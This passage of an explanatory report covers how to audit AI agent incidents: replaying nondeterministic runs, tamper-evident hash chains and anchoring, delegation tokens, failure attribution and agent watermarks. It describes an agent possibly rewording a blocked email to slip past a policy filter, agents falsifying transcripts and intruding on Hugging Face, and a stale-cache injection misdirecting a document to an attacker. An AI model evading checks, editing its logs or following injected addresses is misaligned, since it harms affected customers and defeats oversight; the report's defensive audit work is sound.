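Part of the variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in line with these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. In practice, the output still varies at a temperature of zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token and should in theory produce the same output each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

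Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that keeps only three digits, for example, stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose a little information, and what is lost depends on the order. Thinking Machines Lab finds that when a language model produces text, its operations add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. It therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

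A server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the software adds the same numbers. This can slightly change the result, which occasionally tips the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and every token after that can differ too. The email agent's output could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server at 14:02.

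To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at zero temperature. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

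*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the output. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. In an agent, the difference can spread further, because a different tool query returns different data, and the rest of the run builds on that data.

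### What a faithful re-run needs

To repeat a step exactly, the auditor needs the same model version, the same prompt down to the token, and the same sampling settings, hardware and serving software. Any state the server had kept from earlier in the session must also match. Tool results should come from the record, because a live query might return data that has since been corrected, and a live mail tool would send the email again.

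The server must also remove the effect of batch size during the original run. If the company switches to deterministic serving only for the audit, it will get the same text every time, but that text may be a different one of the 80 from the one the original run produced. Deterministic serving is considerably slower, although the slowdown has shrunk. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with its improved deterministic version. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34.35%. LMSYS's version also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, with each request, so a run can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

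Most operators that rent a model control few of the conditions that affect a re-run's output beyond the prompt and the settings. For them, a re-run that differs from the record is not evidence that anyone altered the record. When all of these conditions are held fixed, a mismatch shows that something that influenced the original run must be missing from the record or wrong in it.

### Changing one input

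An auditor may not need to repeat a run exactly to find a cause. To test whether the outside service's reply led to the disclosure, the auditor can use the same method as the hint test, running the step many times with the original reply and many times with the stranger's address corrected, then comparing how often the email discloses another customer's details.

*SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents respond when their workspace changes during a task, shows how to set up such a comparison. Its software runs the agent to a checkpoint and saves the files, the available tools, the agent's history and settings, and the state of the program controlling it. It then resumes the run twice from that checkpoint, once with an update to the task's circumstances and once without. An operator that saved similar checkpoints could return to the moment before the agent wrote the email.

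Suppose the auditor does this 100 times each way, and the email discloses someone's details in 90 runs with the original reply and 30 with the corrected one. The original reply clearly made disclosure more likely. To judge whether it caused this particular disclosure, the auditor can compare the two rates. At most 30 of the 90 disclosures would have happened with the corrected reply too, so at least 60 depended on the original. The probability that the original reply was necessary in the actual run is therefore at least two-thirds. If the corrected reply had led to no disclosures, the auditor could be close to certain that the original was necessary. These figures assume that the re-runs reproduce the original conditions, and 100 runs leave some sampling error in both rates.

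Re-running the agent with altered inputs has several pitfalls. If the stranger's address appears in two places in the prompt, correcting one may change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting a passage shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the output, so replacing it with neutral text of the same length is better. A long run has far too many inputs to test each one. The auditor can start with those that the record links to the email, and may find others in the chain of thought and the agent's own explanation. Neither has to be reliable, because the auditor checks each suggested input by re-running the agent.

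### A cause that is not in the transcript

All of this assumes that the transcript contains everything that was available to the model. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), the paper on rollbacks mentioned earlier, shows that the transcript may be incomplete.

In the set-up, an agent has to deliver a sensitive document, and the task authorises only one recipient, "finance-desk". The agent first explores a branch of work that contains an attacker's address, "red-canary". The application rejects the branch and deletes it from the transcript, but the server keeps its cache of intermediate results. The agent then decides where to send the document.

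Zhang and Yang ran this decision twice with exactly the same new text, once with the leftover cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, so only the cache could explain a difference. They tested 63 combinations of seven open-weight models, three sources for the attacker's address (a document, a tool result or a user's message) and three kinds of wording (neutral, suggestive or commanding). The attacker's address was absent from the request in all 63, but the model still sent the document to the attacker in 25 of them with the leftover cache. It did so in none with the rebuilt cache. Stating a recipient without a command was enough in 7 of 21 combinations.

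Replacing the attacker's address in the cache with the same number of neutral tokens stopped all 25 misdirected deliveries, which rules out the cache's length as the explanation. A rollback function in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, correctly restored the transcript but left the cache unchanged. An instruction to distrust rejected content only reduced the misdirected deliveries from 25 to 14 across the five models tested with it.

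Zhang and Yang constructed the cases and tested fairly small models, with at most 36 billion parameters, so the 25 in 63 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in live systems. Two models failed in all nine of their combinations, while three never failed. Ordinary prefix caches, which reuse results only for text in the current request, are not affected. Nobody outside the commercial providers knows what their servers keep.

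This case is hard to audit, though. The transcript would contain no trace of "red-canary" before the delivery. If asked about the address in a new session, the agent would have to explain it without the text that led to it. A re-run from the transcript would send the document to the right place. If it did so every time under pinned conditions, the auditor would have good reason to suspect an unrecorded input. An operator with its own servers can log which cache each step used. When a commercial provider hides the cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording that fact. After a rollback, they suggest resending the whole prompt, either without server state or with a changed opening so that the server can't reuse old results.

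### Which questions have answers

With a good record, an auditor can answer some questions about the email without interpreting the model. The stored prompt shows whether the model's input included the stranger's address, if no hidden state was involved. The approval entry shows who authorized the agent to send the email. Re-runs can then show whether the address or a planted instruction affected what the agent did, and roughly how much.

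It is harder to tell whether the agent meant to get around the policy check. The company may well want to know, because the check blocked a first attempt and let a second one through. Re-runs alone won't settle the question, because removing the refusal would change the agent's behaviour whether it had been correcting its mistake or disguising it. A stated plan to avoid the check in the agent's chain of thought would be strong evidence of intent, but the absence of one would prove little.

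Comparing the two drafts may be more useful. If the second draft left out the customer's data, the agent did what the policy required. If it kept the data but reworded it so that the filter no longer recognised it, the agent evaded the check in the sense that matters to the company, regardless of what happened inside the model. The auditor needs the full text of the blocked email to make this comparison.

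## Whether the record can be trusted

An auditor can compare the blocked draft with the sent email only if neither has changed since the harness stored them. The company keeps its log in an ordinary database table that administrators can edit, and someone may have a reason to edit it by the time an auditor arrives.

The auditor has to establish that the entries were true when the harness wrote them, that none are missing, and that nobody changed them afterwards. Cryptography is very good at detecting later changes, but much less help with entries that were false from the start or were never written.

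### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of a record on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | If someone edits an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to verify the entries | Nothing reveals the change |
| 1: append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Nothing in the entries themselves reveals the change |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before | The link to the next entry breaks |
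| 3: signed | Entries or batches of entries have digital signatures | The signature no longer matches, and an outsider can check this without relying on the company's system |

Among the approaches they surveyed, only two gave records any protection that would reveal tampering.

The ranking can mislead, because protection also depends on who controls the storage and the keys. Append-only storage run by another firm may be harder to falsify than a hash chain in a table the company can edit. A signature adds little protection if the key is on the same machine as the log.

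### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Here is a chain for the end of the email run, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

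| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:51, policy check blocks the first email | 0000 | 8f2a |
| 2 | 14:01, employee approves the second email | 8f2a | c41d |
| 3 | 14:02, mail tool sends the second email | c41d | 57be |

If someone changes entry 2 to name a different employee, its hash becomes, say, 19e6, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c41d. An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch and knows that someone changed the log at or before entry 2.

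Harmless changes can also break the link. If a program saves the same entry with its fields in a different order, the hash changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system of the same name that logs agents' actions and avoids this problem by writing every entry in one fixed binary format.

The serious weakness is that anyone can compute a hash. Someone who can edit the whole log can replace c41d with 19e6 in entry 3, then recompute the hashes for that entry and every later one. The chain will be consistent but contain a false approver. The Agent Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds to add an entry, so at that speed someone could rebuild a chain of 10,000 entries in about half a second.

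Someone can delete entries from the end of the chain without recomputing any hashes. No later entry contains the hash of entry 3, so deleting it breaks no link. Deleting the last hundred entries of a longer log also leaves a valid chain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, claim that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody altered or truncated the log. That is true only if the auditor knows the correct final hash or number of entries from another source. This is a problem when investigating incidents, because the last entry is often the harmful action.

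### Keeping the key or the latest hash elsewhere

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose a separate signing service holds the key and signs each new hash as the harness produces it. Someone who rewrites entry 2 would need new signatures for entries 2 and 3. If the service signs each position in the chain only once, it will not issue them.

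A separate signing service protects the log from the agent, from an intruder on the agent's machine and from an administrator without access to the service, but not from whoever controls the service. Aegis signs its entries, which puts it at the top of Nian and colleagues' scale, but a customer in a dispute with the company would still need to ask who holds the key.

The company can also send its latest hash to someone outside, a step known as anchoring. If an outside firm receives 57be at 14:05, the company can't later present a different version of the three entries, because the last hash would not match. The hash lets the outside firm check the log without seeing any customer's data. If the company loses the log, the hash proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

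Anchoring also helps with a fraud that signatures alone don't stop. A company that controls its own key could keep two chains that start the same way and then diverge, and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. Both would pass every internal check. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains the kind of log that browsers use to check website certificates, describes how readers can catch this. Each reader keeps a record of the last version it saw and requires proof that any new version extends it. An operator that lies to one reader must therefore maintain the false version forever, and any two readers who compare their diverging versions will discover the lie. If the operator signed both versions, it can disown one only by claiming that somebody had taken over its systems.

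Bindschaedler and colleagues compare signed summaries, public transparency logs, timestamping authorities and public blockchains as places to anchor a log. They argue that only a blockchain works when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. In their system, the recorder groups entries into batches and publishes one 32-byte value per batch. They project that anchoring 100,000 entries, at 100 per batch, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices.

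Entries written since the last anchor can still be rewritten. At one entry per second, anchoring every 100 entries leaves this window open for up to 100 seconds, and anchoring every 1,000 leaves it open for up to about 17 minutes. The operator could also delay an anchor deliberately, so someone has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties agree on one. They did not test these alternatives against their own system. A blockchain is probably unnecessary for the email agent, since most customers would have little reason to suspect an independent timestamping service of conspiring with the company.

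### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the log has a million entries, and the auditor wants to check only the approval against a hash that the company published at the end of the month. With a simple chain, the auditor has to follow the links from the approval to the end of the log, which could mean processing hundreds of thousands of entries.

A Merkle tree makes the proof that an entry is in the log much shorter. With four entries, the company hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes c and d together to get cd, and hashes ab and cd together to get a single value, the root, which it publishes. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor entry 2 and the hashes a and cd. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes ab and cd together, and checks the result against the published root.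 If the company had changed entry 2 after publishing the root, the two would differ.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof for an entry needs one more hash. A log that starts with one entry reaches 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, so the proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted these trees to logs that keep growing. For a log with 80 million events, its prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if the signing happened elsewhere. An auditor can also verify that today's version of the log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order, without reading either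 version in full.

The tree also helps with privacy, because the company can prove that the approval is in the log without disclosing other customers' entries. The Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. This works only when the auditor agrees to the limit, because each batch also has a master key. Anyone who compels the operator to hand it over can read the whole batch.

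None of these methods prevents tampering, and they detect it only if somebody checks. Crosby and Wallach's design therefore requires whoever adds an event to pass the log's new signed hash to auditors immediately, and it requires the auditors to keep asking for proofs. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular event, it can change that event without being detected. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

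### What current systems record and what they cost

Ojewale and colleagues apply a hash chain to records of a model's life cycle. Their open-source library records events such as fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and changes to settings. It also records approvals and waivers, with the name of the person responsible and the reason given. A developer can add it to a training script with a few lines of code. Their design allows for signatures and outside anchors, but the prototype uses only the hash chain.

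For the email agent, such a trail could show which model version and prompt template were live at 14:02 and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues designed it to record changes to the system, not each step the agent takes, so it wouldn't show the blocked send or the approval of the email itself. They illustrate it with invented cases at a bank and a health system. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of time or storage.

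The Agent Flight Recorder covers the agent's individual actions. Each entry has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources of the information used
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The log entry deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent meant to evade the policy check would therefore need a separate record of the chain of thought. The operator could protect that record by storing its hash in the log entry.

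Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often a check detected the tampering as they added each layer of protection.

| Change to the log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
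| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, diverging log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain missed one position out of ten, the last entry. Somebody trying to hide the final action of a run would choose that position, so the average overstates the protection the chain gives. The pattern also implies that the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did would have escaped detection by the chain at all ten positions, and could probably have escaped detection by the tree as well by rebuilding it, unless a copy of the root existed elsewhere. The last column is the one to rely on in a dispute with the operator.

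The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Most of the extra storage is for the more detailed entries, which take 476 bytes before any protection, and the chain and tree add only 36 bytes. Closing a batch is slower, so about one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, though a live system could do this work in the background.

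These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads on a single computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, and the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event. The numbers will differ in other systems, but overhead is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

### Entries that were false from the start

If the harness writes a false entry and signs it, the signature proves only that the entry hasn't changed since. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could add garbage to their log, which would then preserve it. A chain also fixes the order of entries but doesn't ensure that their times are accurate. An outside receipt from 14:05 shows that the entry for the email existed by then, but the harness supplied the entry's recorded time of 14:02, which could be wrong.

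The best general remedy, used by Shah and Kathrotia, is to have the harness rather than the model write the record to storage the agent can't modify. Otherwise, an agent with shell access might edit or delete its own log, perhaps just while clearing disk space. Agents have also falsified transcripts, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, covered later.

The harness's record can still be wrong, because it depends on what the tools return. If the mail tool returns "sent" for an email that the server later rejects, the harness will record a delivery that never happened. Shah and Kathrotia also assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator can't rewrite the storage. Those assumptions are sensible when the threat is a malicious web page, but a customer who complains may be disputing the operator's honesty.

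Approvals need particular care because they often determine who is responsible. Ojewale and colleagues' command-line tool prompts whoever runs it to enter the decision's owner. If nothing verifies the answer, an employee could enter a manager's name, and the chain would protect that false entry like any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action. The company could then show that the employee's key was used to approve sending this text to this address, but not that the employee read it first.

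Protection added to a log later can't rule out earlier changes. If the company signs its whole log on Friday, after a disclosure on Tuesday, an auditor can rule out changes from Friday onwards, but not changes someone made on Wednesday. Nian and colleagues similarly point out that reconstruction after an incident can piece together surviving evidence but can't strengthen its integrity retroactively.

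An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log can add any new entries they like, and those entries will chain correctly. Earlier entries remain verifiable if their hashes had already reached an outside party. The auditor therefore needs to know when the intrusion began, and shouldn't rely on the log alone to find out.

### Actions that nobody logged

If the agent sent a second email through a route the harness doesn't record, every entry in the chain would still follow correctly from the one before, and the published root would still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the recorder's goals. Their system can detect that a whole batch has disappeared, because the next batch refers to it, but no one can tell from the log alone that an action never reached the recorder.

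Sequence numbers, like those in the *HANSARD* design, reveal a lost entry only if each action is numbered before it is sent to the recorder. If the recorder assigns the numbers as it writes entries, an action that never arrives leaves no gap in the sequence. The gateway that runs the tools would therefore have to do the numbering.

The start and end markers that Nian and colleagues suggest for phases can also go around single tool calls. The harness writes an entry before and after each call, so a start without an end shows that something is missing. A final entry with the total number of entries would also make it possible to detect that someone had cut off the end of a log, provided they couldn't replace that entry too. But a crash leaves the same gaps as deliberate suppression.

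Records held by other parties are stronger evidence because the harness doesn't write them. An auditor can compare the agent's log with the deliveries at the mail gateway, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, or with the database's own list of queries. The model provider's usage records might give a rough count of model calls. When one agent passes a task to another, the Agent Flight Recorder stores the hash of the requesting agent's entry in the receiving agent's log. If the requesting company later deletes its entry, the receiving company still has the hash, which shows that an entry existed. Recovering the instruction requires a copy of the text.

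Checking an agent's log against another party's records also leaves gaps. The other party may keep records for only a few weeks, leave out the disputed detail, or have its own reasons to distort its account. An email gateway's list of deliveries won't include an email that was blocked. Some actions, such as reading a file on the agent's own machine, involve no other party.

Attested hardware could make it harder to bypass the recorder. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which program is running inside it. If the tool gateway ran there, an outsider could compare the statement with a published version of the gateway's code and confirm that the operator hadn't removed the logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work. They warn that someone could steal the key that signs the statements, or that information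 could leak out by a route the hardware doesn't cover. Crosby and Wallach prefer cryptographic proofs to trusted hardware because the hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it. However, their proofs cover only events that reached the log, so they can't replace attestation as a safeguard against events going unrecorded.

Attestation would be most useful if only the protected gateway had the password to the mail server. The agent could then send company email only through code that records it. If the agent found the password to another mail account in a file it could read, it could still send an email that the gateway would not record. Evidence of that email would probably be at the other mail provider or in the recipient's inbox.

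## Who was responsible: people, agents and tools in a chain

Suppose the company's record of the email run is complete and nobody has tampered with it. The recipient still wants to know who was responsible, which can mean three things. The first is what sent the email, which was the mail tool. The second is where the mistake behind the disclosure happened, which may have been earlier, perhaps when the outside service returned a stranger's address. The third is who has to apologise, pay or change something. That is a person or an organisation, and may not appear in a log of tool calls. An auditor can get one of these right and the others wrong, because each needs different evidence.

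### From the tool back to the person

Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user through the agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval in between. In their example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows agent B's call, but not that agent A started the task or that the system picked the skill during the run. An auditor with only this log would probably look for the fault in agent B and not find out about the skill's publisher.

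If a developer had built the skill into agent B, the code would show the connection. But when the agent chooses a skill at run time, only the record of the run can show which skill and version it used and what led to the choice. Runtime tools tend to miss this. Aegis, which intercepts calls before they run, records which component made the call and in which session, but not everything earlier in the chain. Sometimes several agents contribute to the same result, and the auditor has to reconstruct a network of contributions rather than a single chain.

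A log entry can also name the wrong party. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine gives two common causes, shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens. A service account is a login that belongs to a program. If five agents share one, the customer database's log shows the same name for every query, so it can't show which agent read the record. A user token lets software act as a particular employee. If the agent borrows one, the log shows that the employee read the record, which is worse because suspicion falls on an innocent person.

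The magazine proposes giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of its credentials. This seems like the easiest improvement in this area, but it mostly helps people inside the company, since an outsider who is harmed can't look up the company's internal list. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI connected them to the intrusion four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

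A public register could help outsiders identify an agent's owner. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a national system in China that links each agent to a verified legal person or organisation. Two public agencies each store part of the link, and an investigator has to compel both separately to identify an owner. This protects owners from casual exposure, but identifying the owner at the far end of the chain doesn't show an auditor what happened in the middle.

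### What a signed delegation proves

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't establish that anyone authorised what it did. *AI agents need authenticated delegation* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes tokens to fill this gap. Nian and colleagues describe the tokens as agent-specific and signed, with machine-readable policies.

For the email run, such a token might name the employee and the agent, allow the agent to read one customer's records and email that customer, and expire at 17:00. The mail tool would check the signature and the terms before sending anything. If the employee's own key signed the token, the auditor could later show that this key authorised this agent for this kind of action during that period. When one agent hands work to another, the second would need its own token, with permissions no wider than the first agent's.

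Nian and colleagues object that the proposal covers only the moment of authorisation. The token doesn't show which skill the agent used or what it did with the permission. It wouldn't have prevented the disclosure either, since the terms allow an email to the right customer even if it contains a stranger's address. But the token does narrow the auditor's search. If the action broke the terms, the auditor should ask why the tool accepted it, and if it didn't, the auditor should ask whoever wrote the terms why they were so broad.

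### One approval, two payments

A signed approval can be genuine and still not cover the action that cites it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a token that works once, and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the money moved, so it requests the transfer again. Because the first token is spent, the system issues a second one, and another $500 leaves the account. In the log, each transfer has a valid token that the agent used exactly once.

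To find out how often agents ask again, Xu and colleagues ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. The test conditions were designed to provoke these proposals, so the rates don't measure how often double payments occur in practice. But software normally retries after a timeout, and it would be unwise to rely on the model to refrain. Xu and colleagues also tested four published permission systems, and all four let a newly issued permission authorise the same action again in every such test.

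The proposed remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval. The record contains the user, the exact operation with its arguments, the user's confirmation, how many times the agent may use the approval, and when it is valid. A repeated request uses the same record and does not add to the number of permitted uses. Before each call, the system reserves one use and attaches a key to it. If the agent crashes and tries again, it sends the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result without paying twice.

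CapLease stopped every duplicate in the tests. An ordinary server database with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored count, not from a special token. It also depends on the bank honouring the key. Otherwise, CapLease can limit how often the system admits a payment but not how often money moves. The system must also recognise when two requests are equivalent. A simple comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent pairs, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%. I expect this to be harder for emails, which an agent can reword, than for payments.

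Without the count, the person who approved one transfer appears responsible for both, but whoever built or configured the approval system is responsible for the second. The chain can also include people who never touched the run. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled tools that change things as read-only, the initial permission check let unsafe actions through in 97.1% of cases. Whoever wrote the label would be at fault for such a failure.

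### Which step went wrong

Researchers call the search for the agent and step that caused a failure "failure attribution". The best-known test is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs of failed runs by teams of agents, annotated with the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods found the right step in 14.2% of cases, and that long-context models also performed poorly on TRAIL, a 2025 collection of traces in which people had marked the errors.

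Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, later ran three methods on Who&When's complete logs. One, which gave the model the whole log at once, named the right agent in 54.3% of cases but the right step in only 12.5%. Another, which went through the log step by step, named the right agent in 35.2% and the right step in 25.5%. Because a method can be much better at identifying the agent than the step, an auditor should check which one an accuracy figure measures.

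Newer methods try to work out how events depended on each other. DeFA (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies and follows it backwards from the failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that, of the methods its developers compared on Who&When, DeFA was the most accurate at identifying both the agent and the step responsible. AgentRx (2026) also diagnoses failures from execution traces. On the runs in CatchBench, described earlier, even the newest models identified the right step at most half the time. This is accurate enough to help investigators decide where to look first, but far too unreliable to justify blaming a supplier.

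DeFA has to infer which event influenced which. A log that links each output to its inputs records this directly, so better logging should help more than better inference. Dividing the work into stages also helps. Shah and Kathrotia cite STAR, a system for agents that diagnose faults in software services. It splits the diagnosis into four logged stages, so an investigator can see which stage failed, fix it and replay the work from there.

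Finding the step responsible for a failure is difficult partly because there can be more than one. The disclosure would not have happened if the outside service had returned the right address, if the model had compared it with the customer's file, or if the employee had read the draft properly, but a benchmark label has to pick one of these. People also struggle to choose. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai and colleagues, 2026), which Shah and Kathrotia also cite, examined security patches that passed their functional tests but were still vulnerable. The problem rarely began at the edit itself. Judges agreed more about the type of origin than about the exact turn, and they agreed least when the trace contained only the final file. If judges can't agree on the step, that limits how well a model can score against one person's label.

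The wrong address is also an especially hard kind of fault to detect. In ToolMaze, a benchmark of how agents cope when tools fail, recovery dropped most when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code, because the agents trusted the data. The log of such a run contains no error message for an auditor to start from, so the first visible sign of the fault may be the customer's complaint.

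### When only the text is left

Sometimes the auditor has no log, only a report that combines text from several agents without naming them or marking where each one's contribution starts and ends. For such cases, Nian, Cao and colleagues propose implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the model picks its next token, the software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the key and the last few tokens. It slightly changes the probabilities in a pattern unique to that agent, then reverses the shuffle. The text still looks normal, and accuracy on two sets of maths problems didn't change significantly.

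An auditor with a registry of the keys can later score every token against each agent's pattern. A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over a sliding window and looks for points where the highest-scoring agent changes. The auditor then attributes each stretch between those points to the agent with the best score.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models working from the text alone got at most 32%, while random guessing among four agents would get about 25%. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, with no planted signal, got 73% to 77%. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, got 74% to 84%. Much of the gain over the language models is therefore possible without a planted signal, but the new method still beat the best method without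 one by 5 to 12 percentage points.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues also report a much lower accuracy range for this method, 21.51% to 24.45%, at naming the agent that caused a failure on Who&When. The testers had removed all the agents' names from the logs.

| How the model searched the log | Complete log, no signal | Names removed, no signal | Names removed, signal planted |
|---|---|---|---|
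| All at once | 54.33% | 4.17% | 24.45% |
| Step by step | 35.20% | 0.00% | 21.51% |
| Binary search | 44.13% | 0.00% | 21.98% |

The two ranges differ because identifying who wrote a passage is a different task from identifying who caused a failure. The higher range measures how accurately the software identified who wrote each token. For the lower range, the software first had to recover that information, and a language model then had to decide whose mistake caused the failure, which is hard even when the log includes every name. The zeros are weaker evidence of poor performance than they appear, because a model can't name an agent when the transcript contains no names. The signal also did little to help find the step where the mistake occurred. When the model received the whole log at once with the names removed, the signal raised step accuracy only from 9.69% to 10.71%.

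The operator must plant the signal beforehand by adjusting the model's token probabilities, which many companies that rent a model can't do. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate, and don't cover attackers who remove or forge signals. In the email case, the method could show which of several agents wrote the sentence with the stranger's address, but not which agent sent the email or where the address came from.

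Actions need a different kind of mark from text because, as *TRACE* (2026) explains, most of the tokens that would carry a text watermark disappear when an agent's decisions become structured tool calls. *TrajMark* (2026) therefore marks a coding agent's actions, partly by altering some of its requests to read files. But anyone who holds the secret key can produce a valid mark for any label, so the mark is useful within an organisation but weak evidence in a dispute between organisations. *TRACE* also warns that companies that resell access to an agent could remove the marks by editing its logs, which they process for billing.

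### Can blame always be divided?

Even with the whole chain and the decisive step, the company may want to know how much of the responsibility belongs to each participant. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some systems no acceptable division exists. They model a group of people and AI agents and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, subject to four requirements:

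- Attributability: a member gets a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome when it acted.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The trouble arises in loops, where agents adapt to people's responses and people adapt to theirs. For each AI agent in the loop, they multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result among these agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, and that only members of the loop can bear responsibility for those outcomes. With n members in the smallest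 such loop:

Total responsibility available ≤ n × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires this total to reach 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

Suppose the email agent and the employee form a loop of two, because the agent adapts to her corrections. The threshold is then 0.5. If the agent scores 0.8 on acting outside her approval and 0.7 on independent beliefs, Λ is 0.56. Neither can take a share above 0.44, so at least 12% of the responsibility goes to nobody.

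None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three main examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system scores 0.621, both against a threshold of 0.667, and a system for government offices has no loops. They get a case above the threshold by raising the trading agents' autonomy until Λ reaches 0.7, which leaves 10% unassigned. They also checked the theorem on 3,000 synthetic systems, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent. Nobody has measured these autonomy scores in a live deployment.

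### What the proof assumes

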